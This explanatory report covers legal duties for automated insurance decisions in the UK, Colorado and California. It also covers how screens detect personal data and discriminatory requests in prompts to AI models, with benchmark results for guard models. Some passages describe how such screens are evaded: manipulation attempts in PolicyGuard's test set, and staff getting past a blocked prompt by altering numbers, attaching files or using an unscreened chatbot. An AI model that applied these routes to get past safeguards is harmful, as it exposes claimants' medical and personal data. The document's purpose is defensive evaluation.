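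The ICO published this guidance as a draft on 31 March 2026, and it is probably still not final. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November, the regulator's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". The articles themselves are binding in the meantime. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledged evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

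A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that, for this code, the regulator has been collecting evidence about AI agents, including what they log and which company is legally responsible for the data they use.

### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the governor signed its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original act was due to take effect. The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

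The law can cover a decision that a person made, unlike the European data protection rules. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. If an adjuster followed a system's recommendation to deny a claim, the law would still apply even though the adjuster signed the decision.

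The organisation must give notice that it uses such a system. After an adverse decision, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. The person affected can then correct wrong personal data and ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the organisation must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act does not define that phrase, so an organisation might argue that reviewing a dispute over a small sum would cost too much. The state attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027.

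The act defines meaningful human review in more detail than the EU or UK statutes. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must know what the system is for, its important limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind the output. They must also consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not "default to the system output".

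The requirement to consider primary evidence addresses the omission errors that a summary can cause. An adjuster who read only the assistant's account of the doctor's letter would not have met this requirement. Anthropic's usage policy does not specify whether a reviewer must consider primary evidence.

But few insurance customers will benefit. The act covers claims decisions, but it treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to an existing Colorado statute on algorithms and external consumer data. That statute prohibits unfair discrimination but does not give refused claimants a review. Insurers not subject to it must still make the disclosures that follow an adverse decision. The act also exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, including health insurers, from its main duties except on employment.

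The law also exempts summaries. It does not cover a tool that only organises or presents information for a person, without a recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. This leaves the same gap as Anthropic's exemption for internal summaries.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure and review duties, so a claimant who never gets a review cannot sue under the act. If the attorney general's office considers a breach fixable, it must generally give the organisation 60 days to fix it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

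### California

California's privacy agency has written rules on automated decisions under the state's consumer privacy law. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. As in Europe, the rules don't apply to decisions that receive this kind of review. Otherwise, the business must give notice beforehand and generally let people opt out of the automated process. Many businesses can instead offer an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision.

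The rules apply to decisions about financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Earlier drafts also listed insurance, but the agency removed it before adopting the final version. Insurance does not count as a financial service either, because the definition covers things like loans, deposit accounts and money transfers.

### The denied holiday claim under each law

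In the table's example, the insurer sells the same travel policy in each place, and its assistant recommends denying the claim because of the doctor's letter.

| Law | Is this denial covered? | If the adjuster properly reviews it first | If nobody reviews it first | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, on the Commission's draft reading | No oversight duty | No oversight duty | 2 December 2027 |
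| GDPR Article 22 | Yes, if solely automated | Article 22 does not apply | Unlawful without explicit consent or a suitable law, because the decision uses health data | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D | Yes, if solely automated | These articles do not apply | Needs consent, or a contractual or legal basis plus a public-interest condition; the claimant gets the four safeguards | 5 February 2026 |
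| Colorado SB 26-189 | In principle, but the act treats most insurers as compliant | No right to a further review from most insurers | No right to a review from most insurers | 1 January 2027 |
| California's rules | No, insurance is not listed | No duty | No duty | 1 January 2027 |

Only the EU and UK data protection laws give the insurer a strong reason to have an adjuster look at this claim. But if the assistant runs on Claude, the insurer's contract requires a review of the denial whichever row applies.

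Some of the answers would be different for health insurance. The EU AI Act would apply from December 2027 to a health insurer setting an individual's premium. A separate California law has applied since January 2025 to health insurers that refuse to pay for treatment. Under that law, only a licensed physician or other competent health professional, not an AI tool, may deny care as medically unnecessary. The professional must review the case before the decision, whether or not the patient asks, and the company has no way to avoid this requirement.

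### Whether review duties legitimise poor systems

Ben Green, who researches algorithms in government, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required human input to be meaningful. Green argued that all of them depend on people noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people do badly.

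Green concluded from this that a review requirement makes a system look safe even if the reviewer cannot catch its errors, so an agency can justify adopting a faulty or contested algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off its results. In Green's view, when something goes wrong, the blame falls on that official and not on the people who bought or built the system. The adjuster is in a similar position, because Anthropic's policy makes her responsible for what she approves even though she chose neither the model nor the number of claims she must clear in a day.

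One reply is that reviewers can do more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, distinguishes nine roles for them. These include correcting mistakes, giving reasons for a decision, answering for it, slowing the process down, and treating the person affected with dignity. A reviewer who is mediocre at catching errors might still fill some of the other roles well. The man with the bad back can ask an adjuster why an examination counted as treatment, and she has to give an answer that someone else can check. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role they intend a reviewer to fill, because the training and powers the reviewer needs depend on it.

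This reply is convincing about the right to challenge a decision. The claimant may know something the system doesn't, such as that the January appointment ended without a prescription. If he requests a review, he can provide that evidence, whereas an adjuster who checks a recommendation in advance has only the file. But this safeguard works only if people request reviews. KFF, an American health-policy organisation, found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of the in-network claims that insurers on the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, denied in 2023. The insurers upheld 56% of the appealed denials, so more than four in ten appeals succeeded at least in part. Those figures are not specific to AI, but they suggest that a right to review on request leaves many wrong denials uncorrected.

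The reply is less convincing about accountability. An adjuster can answer for a decision only if she had the time, evidence and authority to decide otherwise. Without these, naming her gives the claimant someone to blame but doesn't fix the system.

The force of Green's criticism also depends on what else the law requires. In the AI Act, human oversight supplements duties on matters such as risk management, data quality and accuracy, and Article 14 presents it as especially important for risks that remain after those duties are met. A supplier therefore cannot excuse an inaccurate system by pointing to the overseer. The criticism applies more strongly to the data protection rules in the EU, the UK and California, because there human review releases the company from the specific duties on automated decisions. General duties such as fairness and data accuracy remain in EU and UK law, but the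 claimant loses the specific right to contest the result, even though nobody outside the company has measured the quality of the review.

Green would instead require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. Public approval makes little sense for a private travel insurer, but the evidence requirement is easy to adapt, since an insurer could test whether its adjusters catch wrong recommendations before relying on them to do so. None of the five laws in the table expressly requires that test.

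## Detecting personal and confidential data in prompts

Only the input screen can keep private details in a prompt from reaching the model, because an adjuster's review happens after the model has received them. The screen checks for personal data, which is information about an identifiable person, such as the claimant's name, patient number and back trouble. It also checks for confidential data that the organisation has other reasons to protect, such as a password or the sum an insurer has set aside to settle a lawsuit.

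Most estimates of how often staff enter personal or confidential data into AI tools come from security vendors, which have a commercial interest in high numbers because they sell software to prevent it. Harmonic Security (2025), in *From Payrolls to Patents*, reported sensitive data in 8.5% of the workplace prompts it examined from late 2024. For the second quarter of 2025, the company reported sensitive data in about 4% of prompts and 22% of uploaded files. Another vendor, Cyberhaven, estimated in 2025 that 34.8% of the company data employees put into AI tools was sensitive, but this isn't comparable with Harmonic's figures because it measures a share of data rather than of prompts. Each vendor also defines "sensitive" in its own way and draws its data from its own customers.

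A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, relied on employees' answers rather than a vendor's detector. Almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, which included uploading sensitive company information to public tools. But because the survey asked about habits, an insurer can't use it to predict how many future prompts will contain a medical letter.

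### Patterns and checksums

Searching for sensitive data by its format takes less computing power than other methods. A programmer writes a pattern, usually a regular expression, that matches any text of a certain shape, such as 16 digits in groups of four. Patterns run almost instantly on an ordinary computer and always give the same result for the same text.

Many harmless numbers have the same shape as sensitive ones, so screens often add a checksum, a calculation that genuine numbers are built to satisfy. Payment cards use the Luhn check. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. The number 4111 1111 1111 1111, which payment companies publish for testing software, works out like this:

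| | First four | Second four | Third four | Last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | 4 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| After doubling | 8 1 2 1 | 2 1 2 1 | 2 1 2 1 | 2 1 2 1 |
| Sum | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The total is 30, so the number passes.

About one random 16-digit number in ten also passes. The last digit is never doubled, so it adds its own value to the total. Whatever the first 15 digits are, exactly one of the ten possible last digits brings the total to a multiple of 10. In the test number, the first 15 digits contribute 29, so the last digit must be 1.

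Suppose the insurer's claim references were random 16-digit numbers. A screen that relied on length and the Luhn check would wrongly flag about 100 of every 1,000 references as payment card numbers. Requiring the number to start with 4, as Visa cards do, would reduce this to about ten, but the screen would miss other brands. A better screen would also look for nearby words such as "card" or "expires".

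The Luhn check was designed to catch typing errors, and it catches any single wrong digit. If a handler mistypes one digit of a customer's 16-digit card number, a screen that relies on the check will miss the number, even though the other 15 digits are correct. A test card number passes the check but belongs to nobody, so the screen needs a list of exceptions to avoid flagging it.

Pattern matching works well for bank account numbers, tax numbers and other identifiers with a fixed format. It can also find a name in a predictable place, such as after "Patient:" at the top of a doctor's letter. It will usually miss the same name in the middle of a sentence, and it has no general way to recognise that "he could barely stand by February" describes someone's health.

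### Named-entity recognition

Named-entity recognition uses a model trained on labelled text to mark names of people, places and organisations. In "Brandt examined him in Leeds", the model can infer from the surrounding words that Brandt is probably a person and Leeds a place. This method needs more computing power than pattern matching, and it makes mistakes that pattern matching doesn't. For example, it may mark "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease" as a person.

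Presidio, a free detector from Microsoft, combines pattern matching with named-entity recognition. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a newer and larger model that looks for eight categories of personal data. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) evaluated that model on 32 benchmarks and compared it with Presidio using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and detection rate. The Privacy Filter scored higher on every dataset labelled for personal data, by 0.12 to 0.42. It did better mainly on names and addresses, which vary between cultures, and it failed on non-Latin scripts. An insurer with Greek or Arabic-speaking customers would need a different detector for letters in those languages.

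A detector can also perform poorly on types of data it wasn't built to find. *PIIBench* (2026) combined many types of personal and financial data in one test, and the best F1 score, achieved by Presidio, was only 0.14. Each detector covered just a small share of the types. Presidio has a recogniser for payment cards but found none of the 23 in the test, possibly because invented card numbers often fail the Luhn check. If so, Presidio was right to reject them, and the fault is in the test.

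*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) points out that detectors that do well on benchmarks may still flag many harmless prompts. It therefore compared detection rates with each detector set to a false positive rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At that rate, an insurer with 10,000 harmless prompts a day would get about ten false flags a day. The paper's own detector outperformed one from NVIDIA in all eight languages of one dataset, though a test by a detector's developers is weaker evidence than an outside one.

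An organisation can train a detector on its own documents. In the Privacy Filter evaluation, a custom-trained detector overtook the ready-made one after roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples, or about 1,000 for synthetic medical text. Someone has to read each document to label it, but an insurer could label that many letters in a few weeks.

### Matching the organisation's own records

The insurer already has a list of its customers, the people it most needs to protect. In exact matching, software converts each customer's name, policy number and date of birth into a hash, a code that is always the same for the same input. It then hashes the words and numbers in each prompt and looks for matches.

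A match on a long policy number is almost certainly real, but names can produce false matches, because a large insurer will have customers called Rose, Mark and Grace, which are also ordinary English words. The usual remedy is to require a match on two details from the same record, such as a surname and a date of birth.

Exact matching can distinguish a real customer's number from a random one of the same format, which a checksum can't do. But it misses anyone who isn't in the table. If the doctor's letter mentions an illness of the claimant's sister, who has no policy with the company, nothing matches. It also misses misspelt surnames and customers who joined after the last update.

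The lookup takes little computing, and most of the work is in keeping the table current and safe. Hashing gives limited protection to short details such as dates of birth, because a thief could hash every possible date and compare the results. The insurer should therefore add a secret key to the calculation.

A related method, document fingerprinting, stores codes for a standard form or a confidential report and looks for copies. It can recognise a page of the insurer's unpublished accounts that an employee pastes into a prompt, but not the employee's summary of that page.

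### Language models that read a written policy

A guard model can apply rules written in ordinary language, including rules about information with no fixed format. In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) built such a screen for AI coding agents because developers may accidentally paste passwords or customer data into them.

PolicyGuard intercepts each prompt before it reaches the agent and sends it to a guard model together with a policy file. The 106-line file lists eight categories of sensitive content, explains when to allow, block or review a prompt, and gives 12 examples. If the guard model takes more than ten seconds, fails or returns an unrecognisable answer, PolicyGuard blocks the prompt. Park and colleagues chose this because a leak is irreversible, while a wrongly blocked prompt only inconveniences a developer.

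Changing the screen requires editing the file but no programming. Park and colleagues improved their first draft by adding ten lines in about 15 minutes. One new rule required the model to block text with Korean confidentiality markings. Another required it to judge a password by its format, even if the user said the password was only for testing.

They then froze the file and ran it once on 927 prompts they had kept separate. PolicyGuard stopped 355 of the 368 prompts it should have stopped, or 96.5%. This "effective block rate" is a detection rate that counts a review verdict as a block. Fewer than 2% of verdicts were reviews, so blocks alone would still have stopped more than 90%. PolicyGuard also stopped 17 of the 559 acceptable prompts, a false positive rate of 3.0%.

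With the same policy file, other models did worse:

| Guard model | Effective block rate | False positive rate | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 96.5% | 3.0% | 0.67 seconds |
| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 6.3% | 0.35 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 1.8% | 0.86 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 14.7% | 0.37 seconds |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 86.4% to 96.5% "across four different LLMs", which leaves out Llama's 64.1%. The best result came from a model made by OpenAI, where two of the three authors work. An insurer that changes the model its screen uses should test the screen again, even if the policy stays the same.

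The wording of the policy mattered too. With a one-line instruction in place of the policy file, the best model stopped only 60.1% of the sensitive prompts. Park and colleagues also report that ordinary prose worked better than the same rules in JSON, a structured data format. That result is harder to trust because the JSON version's block rate of 92.7% and false positive rate of 1.3% imply an accuracy of about 96%, but the paper gives 90.7%.

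Some of these errors could also occur in a claims department. Two of the 13 missed prompts contained partial details that were sensitive only in combination, and four contained confidential business information that nobody had marked as such. Seven of the 17 false alarms were questions about procedure, such as how to replace an access key. A claims handler who asks how to store medical records could trigger the same kind of false alarm.

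The test is weak evidence of how well PolicyGuard would screen medical letters. Park and colleagues used synthetic prompts that imitated what developers type, because companies don't release real ones. Each prompt stood alone, so the test didn't cover conversations in which the user gives a name in one message and a diagnosis in the next. More than a quarter of the sensitive prompts in the full dataset were attempts to manipulate the guard model, so 96.5% is not a detection rate for personal data. Park and colleagues didn't compare PolicyGuard with a pattern-based detector, and nobody who knew the policy tried to get around it.

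Sensitive prompts also made up 40% of the test, a much higher share than an insurer should expect. If only 1% of prompts broke a rule, about one in four of the same screen's flags would be correct.

A guard model also has to receive the prompt to check it. Park and colleagues ran theirs on Amazon's cloud. If the insurer did the same, Amazon would receive the doctor's letter before the guard model had checked whether it could be shared. The insurer would need a contract that allows this, or a guard model on its own computers.

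### Sensitive data and context

*REDACT* (2026) independently compared rule-based detectors with language models. It tested three detectors (Presidio, the OpenAI Privacy Filter and GLiNER) and two general language models (GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). The sample was 1,000 records from a benchmark that covers 25 languages and 51 types of personal data.

The rule-based detector found only 7% of the data in the benchmark's most sensitive tier, which is based on the GDPR. It also did poorly when the text disclosed something without stating it word for word. The language models did better in both cases, and their results were better on the most sensitive data than on the rest. This is a strong argument against relying on patterns alone to detect health data. An overall score would have hidden the problem, because a detector can score well by finding thousands of email addresses while missing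 nearly every diagnosis.

Removing names doesn't necessarily make a prompt anonymous, so a detector that looks only for names can miss personal data. Suppose a claims handler leaves out a claimant's name but writes that she is 34, lives in a town of 100,000 people, and cancelled her honeymoon because of a disease that affects one person in 50,000. On average, two people in a town that size have the disease, and her age and the cancelled honeymoon probably identify her.

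A name alone may be harmless. The prompt "Write a thank-you note to Maria Schmidt" contains personal data under the GDPR, but blocking it would do little to protect her. A screen that flags every name would also flag a large share of an insurer's letters.

Whether a detail is allowed can also depend on why someone is using it. The insurer's rules permit health details only when a claim depends on them, so the same diagnosis could be acceptable from a claims handler but a breach from a colleague in marketing. A guard model can apply that rule only if the software passes it information about who is asking and why, because the letter is identical in both cases.

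### Microsoft Purview and Copilot

Purview, Microsoft's data-protection software, can screen prompts to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in programs such as Word and Excel. Administrators choose what to look for from a catalogue of "sensitive information types". Office 365 IT Pros' *Purview Launches New DLP Policy to Control Copilot Prompts* (2025) reports that the catalogue has more than 300 types, most of them patterns. An organisation can add its own, such as the code name of a planned merger. Administrators can also set the minimum confidence for a match and the number of matches a prompt must contain before a rule applies.

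When a prompt matches, Purview can block it completely. The user sees a message saying that the organisation doesn't allow the request, and Copilot neither answers nor uses the text in a search. Purview can instead block only the web search. Copilot then answers from company files and emails that the user already has permission to open, without sending the matching text to Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

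If the insurer trusts Copilot with customer data but doesn't want the data to reach a search engine, blocking web search is enough. If its policy bans the data from Copilot, it has to block the prompt. The two rules have the same condition and differ only in the action. Bertram (2026) warns in *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data* that an administrator who copies one can therefore easily enforce the wrong behaviour.

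Microsoft provides a default policy that starts in simulation mode, in which Purview logs matches and alerts administrators but lets the prompts through. An insurer can use the results to find rules that produce too many false alarms before the policy interrupts anyone's work. But Purview will keep recording leaks without stopping them until someone switches the policy to enforcement.

The default policy looks for data such as passport numbers, tax numbers, bank accounts, payment cards, access keys and IP addresses, but not names or diagnoses. If a British handler pasted in the doctor's letter, the policy could catch the claimant's National Health Service number but would miss his name and his back trouble. Detecting the hospital's own patient number would require a custom type.

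Purview wouldn't catch even the NHS number if the handler attached the letter as a file, because it checks only the text typed into the prompt, according to Microsoft's documentation. *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Information security and compliance, 2026), a specialist's blog post, reports that this was still true at the start of December 2026. Microsoft had announced attachment scanning at its Ignite conference in November, and according to the post, most of the features announced there should enter public preview in January 2027. The gap is serious for a claims department because medical letters usually arrive as files. Files are also several times more likely than typed prompts to contain sensitive data, if Harmonic's figures are even roughly right.

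Purview has a separate control, based on sensitivity labels, for files already stored in the company's Microsoft systems. For example, an administrator can stop Copilot from using the content of any file labelled "Highly Confidential", although the file may still appear in an answer's citations. This works only if the file has the correct label.

Changes to the rules can take up to four hours to take effect, according to Microsoft's documentation from when prompt blocking was still in preview. If the insurer added a merger's code name at 9 a.m., staff might be able to use it in prompts until 1 p.m. It would be safer to add the name the day before telling anyone about the merger.

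Purview can't use document fingerprints to screen Copilot prompts. Office 365 IT Pros found this by making a fingerprint of an American tax form and trying to add it to a rule. An insurer that relies on fingerprints to keep its standard medical form out of emails can't reuse them for Copilot.

In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) listed plans to extend the same policies to Cowork, another of its AI products, with general release due in October. One policy could then cover both products, in which case a mistake in it could affect both.

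### Redaction and blocking

Once a screen finds sensitive data, it can block the prompt or redact the data and send the rest. Redaction seems the better choice for the insurer because the handler still gets an answer, but it depends much more on the detector than blocking does.

Suppose a letter contains five identifying details, and a detector has an 80% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Redaction works only if the detector finds all five, which happens 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the time. Otherwise, at least one detail reaches the model. Blocking works if the detector finds any of the five, so it fails only 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of the time. Real errors are not independent, since a detector that can't process Greek text may miss every detail in a Greek letter. Even so, a detector that is good enough for blocking may be poor for redaction.

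Redaction can also damage the answer. The back-surgery claim depends on whether a doctor treated the claimant in the year before he bought the policy. If the screen replaces both dates with "[DATE]", the assistant can't work this out. If it removes the medical details as well, the assistant has nothing to compare with the exclusion. It may say that it lacks the information, or it may guess, which is worse because the handler might not notice.

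If the screen replaces both the claimant's name and his sister's with "[NAME]", the assistant may treat her illness as his and recommend denying the claim. Numbered labels such as "[PERSON 1]" and "[PERSON 2]" avoid this. The insurer can keep a list of which label belongs to whom and use it to restore the real names in the answer. It can also disguise dates by moving them all by the same number of days, which preserves the time between the appointment and the purchase.

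A language model may be better than a conventional detector at choosing what to remove. Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025), in *CTIGuardian*, compared redaction by language models with redaction by Presidio and found that the language models balanced privacy and usefulness better. However, the redacted text was answers from a model trained on cybersecurity reports, so the result is only indirect evidence about prompts from claims staff.

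When a prompt is blocked, the handler gets no answer, and if she has a deadline she may look for a way around the block. She could retype the number with an extra character in the middle, attach the text as a file, or use a chatbot on her own phone, which the insurer doesn't screen. Office 365 IT Pros is less concerned about Copilot's refusals and describes them as a harmless way to teach staff what not to enter. That is plausible for someone looking up a colleague by social security number, but less so for a handler who needs the letter to do her job.

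The better response therefore depends on whether the task requires the data. The assistant doesn't need the claimant's name or patient number to interpret an exclusion clause, so the insurer can redact them with little effect on the answer. It can't assess the claim without the medical history, which is why the screen held the rest of the prompt for the privacy officer. The screen should block or redact passwords, but if one has already reached an outside model, the insurer also has to change it.

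## Detecting prohibited and discriminatory requests

A prompt can break a rule without containing any personal or confidential data. "Reject applicants over 50" identifies nobody, so a detector that looks for names, ID numbers and diagnoses would miss it. To catch it, the screen has to recognise what the user is asking the model to do, which usually takes a guard model.

### How a guard model works

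As in PolicyGuard, the insurer's software sends the guard model the prompt and a written policy that contains categories and usually some examples. The guard model returns either a label, such as "violates" or "allowed", or a score that the software compares with a threshold.

Google's guard model, ShieldGemma, returns a score. Like other language models, it calculates a raw number for every word it could write next. The software asks whether the text breaks the policy and uses only the numbers for "Yes" (*y*) and "No" (*n*):

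score = eʸ / (eʸ + eⁿ)

If *y* is 2.0 and *n* is 0.5, the score is about 0.82. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), an audit of eight language models as moderators, treated any ShieldGemma score above 0.5 as a violation.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, writes out its reasoning before it gives a label, so a flag reviewer can see which rule the model applied. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't match the policy, so the reviewer still needs the policy itself.

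### Fixed categories and policies read at run time

Many later guard models followed the pattern of Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023. Its third version sorts text into 14 hazard categories that it learned in training. The hate category covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". "Reject applicants over 50" is discriminatory but doesn't obviously demean anyone. An insurer that relied on this category might catch abusive language but miss requests for unfair decisions.

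In contrast, gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy it receives with the prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it when the subject is nuanced, when developers have too few examples to train a classifier, and when a well-explained label matters more than a fast one. The model suits the insurer, which probably has few recorded examples of discriminatory prompts. According to OpenAI's evaluation, a classifier trained for the task on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

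Several newer guard models also accept custom policies. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026), released in June, checks text and images in several languages. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small model, released in August, that treats each rule as a yes-or-no question and runs on a single 16 GB graphics card. Mistral offers no hosted version, so an insurer would have to run Shieldstral itself, which would also avoid sending the doctor's letter to another outside company. *Jev-Guard* (2026), released in October, is designed for organisations with many policies. It finds the relevant policy in an editable tree, with branches such as privacy and legal compliance, then classifies the text under that policy.

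### Test results

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 texts, about 55% of which counted as harmful. The table shows four of the models, with size in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Size is a rough guide to how much computation a model needs.

| Guard model | Size | Detection rate | False positive rate |
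|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4 | 84% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8 | 77% | 31% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 33% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | 25% | 7% |

The false positive rates here are calculated from the paper's precision and detection rates. Its charts show higher false positive rates for some models, but those are inconsistent with its accuracy figures.

A detection rate of 25% would make gpt-oss-safeguard almost useless, but it did best in the PolicyGuard test. The two tests used different tasks and policies, and the wording of the policies had a large effect on PolicyGuard's results.

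The labels in the larger test are also doubtful. For all the "safe" texts and most of the harmful ones, the labels came from Perspective, an older classifier that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. Harsh and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as harmful, and about four-fifths of the "safe" texts scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Many of the apparent errors may therefore be disagreements between two classifiers about borderline text.

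Other tests rank the models differently. Harsh and colleagues found that ShieldGemma missed more than half of the harmful texts, whereas *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 guard models, found that the ShieldGemma models flagged far too much. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced models in *TRACE*, missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones. But it did badly on the models' final answers, with an F1 score of only 0.30. An insurer would do better to test a few guard models on its own prompts than to pick the top model in a published ranking.

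Some tests focus on harmless requests that contain alarming words. An adjuster might write, "The explosion killed two people. Is our policyholder liable?" A guard model that reacts to "explosion" and "killed" would block her legitimate question. On a test of this kind, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its model, LR-Guard, wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless prompts and missed 3.3% of the harmful ones. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that were harmful, was 99%, but these figures imply that about nine in ten of the test prompts were harmful. Precision would be much lower at an insurer, where harmful prompts are rarer.

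### Rules with exceptions

Guard models handle the exceptions in company policies poorly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations with policies of 16 to 33 rules on average and asked them to list every rule each conversation broke. The table shows how often two models got the whole list right.

| Model and method | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions |
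|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% |

This measure is strict, because a typical conversation broke about six rules and one mistake made the whole list count as wrong. An insurer that only needs to know whether a prompt broke any rule should see better results. Even so, the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is a strong reason not to paste a long policy full of exceptions into a small guard model.

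Checking one rule at a time helped because each rule came with the exceptions and conditions that applied to it. Someone has to match these to the rules beforehand, and the guard model has to check each conversation once per rule. For the policies with exceptions, that meant an average of about 29 checks per conversation instead of one.

### Computing cost

A guard model that reasons in writing takes a lot of computation because the whole network runs again for each word or part of a word. Shieldstral avoids this by producing its score in a single run, but the privacy officer can't tell from a score why the model flagged a prompt.

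Jev-Guard classified 93.7% of 7,033 test cases correctly. It took an average of 0.24 seconds to find and apply the policy, while gpt-oss-safeguard took a median of 0.67 seconds on a different set of prompts, from PolicyGuard. Either delay would hardly bother a claims handler who already waits several seconds for an answer, but the cost of running these checks could matter at a company with millions of users. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI spent up to 16% of its total computing power on safety reasoning in some launches.

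OpenAI reduces computation by using small, fast classifiers to choose which content its slower reasoning model checks. If the classifiers flag 10% of all prompts, the reasoning model does a tenth of the work. But it never checks the breaches that the classifiers miss. If the classifiers flag 95% of breaches and the reasoning model catches 90% of those, together they catch 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. The classifiers should therefore have a high detection rate, even if they also flag many harmless prompts.

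### Turning "no unfair treatment" into a policy

A guard model can't reliably apply a rule such as "no unfair treatment", because people disagree about what is unfair. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria for what violates it and what doesn't, and four to six short examples close to the boundary. The insurer's version might look like this:

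| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Label the request VIOLATES, ALLOWED or REVIEW. Give the reason in one sentence. |
| Definition | Unfair treatment means giving a person a worse result, or an extra hurdle, because of age, sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability or sexual orientation, or because of a detail used in place of one of these. |
| VIOLATES | Asks to reject, delay, rank lower or investigate people for one of these reasons. Uses graduation year, birthplace or first language to select people when the task doesn't require it. |
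| ALLOWED | Applies a term of the policy that the claimant bought, including an age limit or medical exclusion. Reports or quotes discrimination. Checks whether decisions are fair. |
| REVIEW | Selects people by postcode, name or nationality and gives a business reason. |

It would also need examples near the boundary:

- "She is 81 and her policy covers travellers up to 80. Is she covered?" ALLOWED
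- "Ask everyone over 75 for a second medical certificate." VIOLATES
- "He says we refused him because he is Roma. Summarise his complaint." ALLOWED
- "Check all claims from this street. Three had the same forged invoice." REVIEW

The definition replaces "unfair" with a worse result and a prohibited reason, both of which the guard model can look for. The complaint is a useful example because Zhang and colleagues found that models often match a keyword without checking who made a statement or whether the text denies it. Without this example, the guard model might block staff who handle discrimination complaints.

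OpenAI advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. In its early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 300 to 450 words, worked best. The insurer's draft is shorter, so it has room for more examples.

A clearer definition doesn't always improve the guard model's judgement. Chance and Chang tested this on reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted community use among themselves with pride or affection. When they told ShieldGemma that reclaimed uses were acceptable, its average score fell by 0.13 for those uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The change reduced false alarms partly by making the model more lenient overall. Definitions helped GPT-4o but made Llama 3 less accurate. The insurer should therefore rerun both acceptable prompts and violations after each edit, since checking only the acceptable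 prompts wouldn't reveal any violations the model has started to miss.

### What a screen can see of bias

Even a perfect guard model can find bias only if the prompt contains evidence of it. Here we apply the insurer's policy to four prompts, two from its personnel department and two from claims.

| Prompt | What the screen can see | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Reject applicants over 50." | An open instruction to discriminate by age | VIOLATES |
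| "Shortlist applicants who graduated after 2010." | A proxy for age, which the policy lists | VIOLATES |
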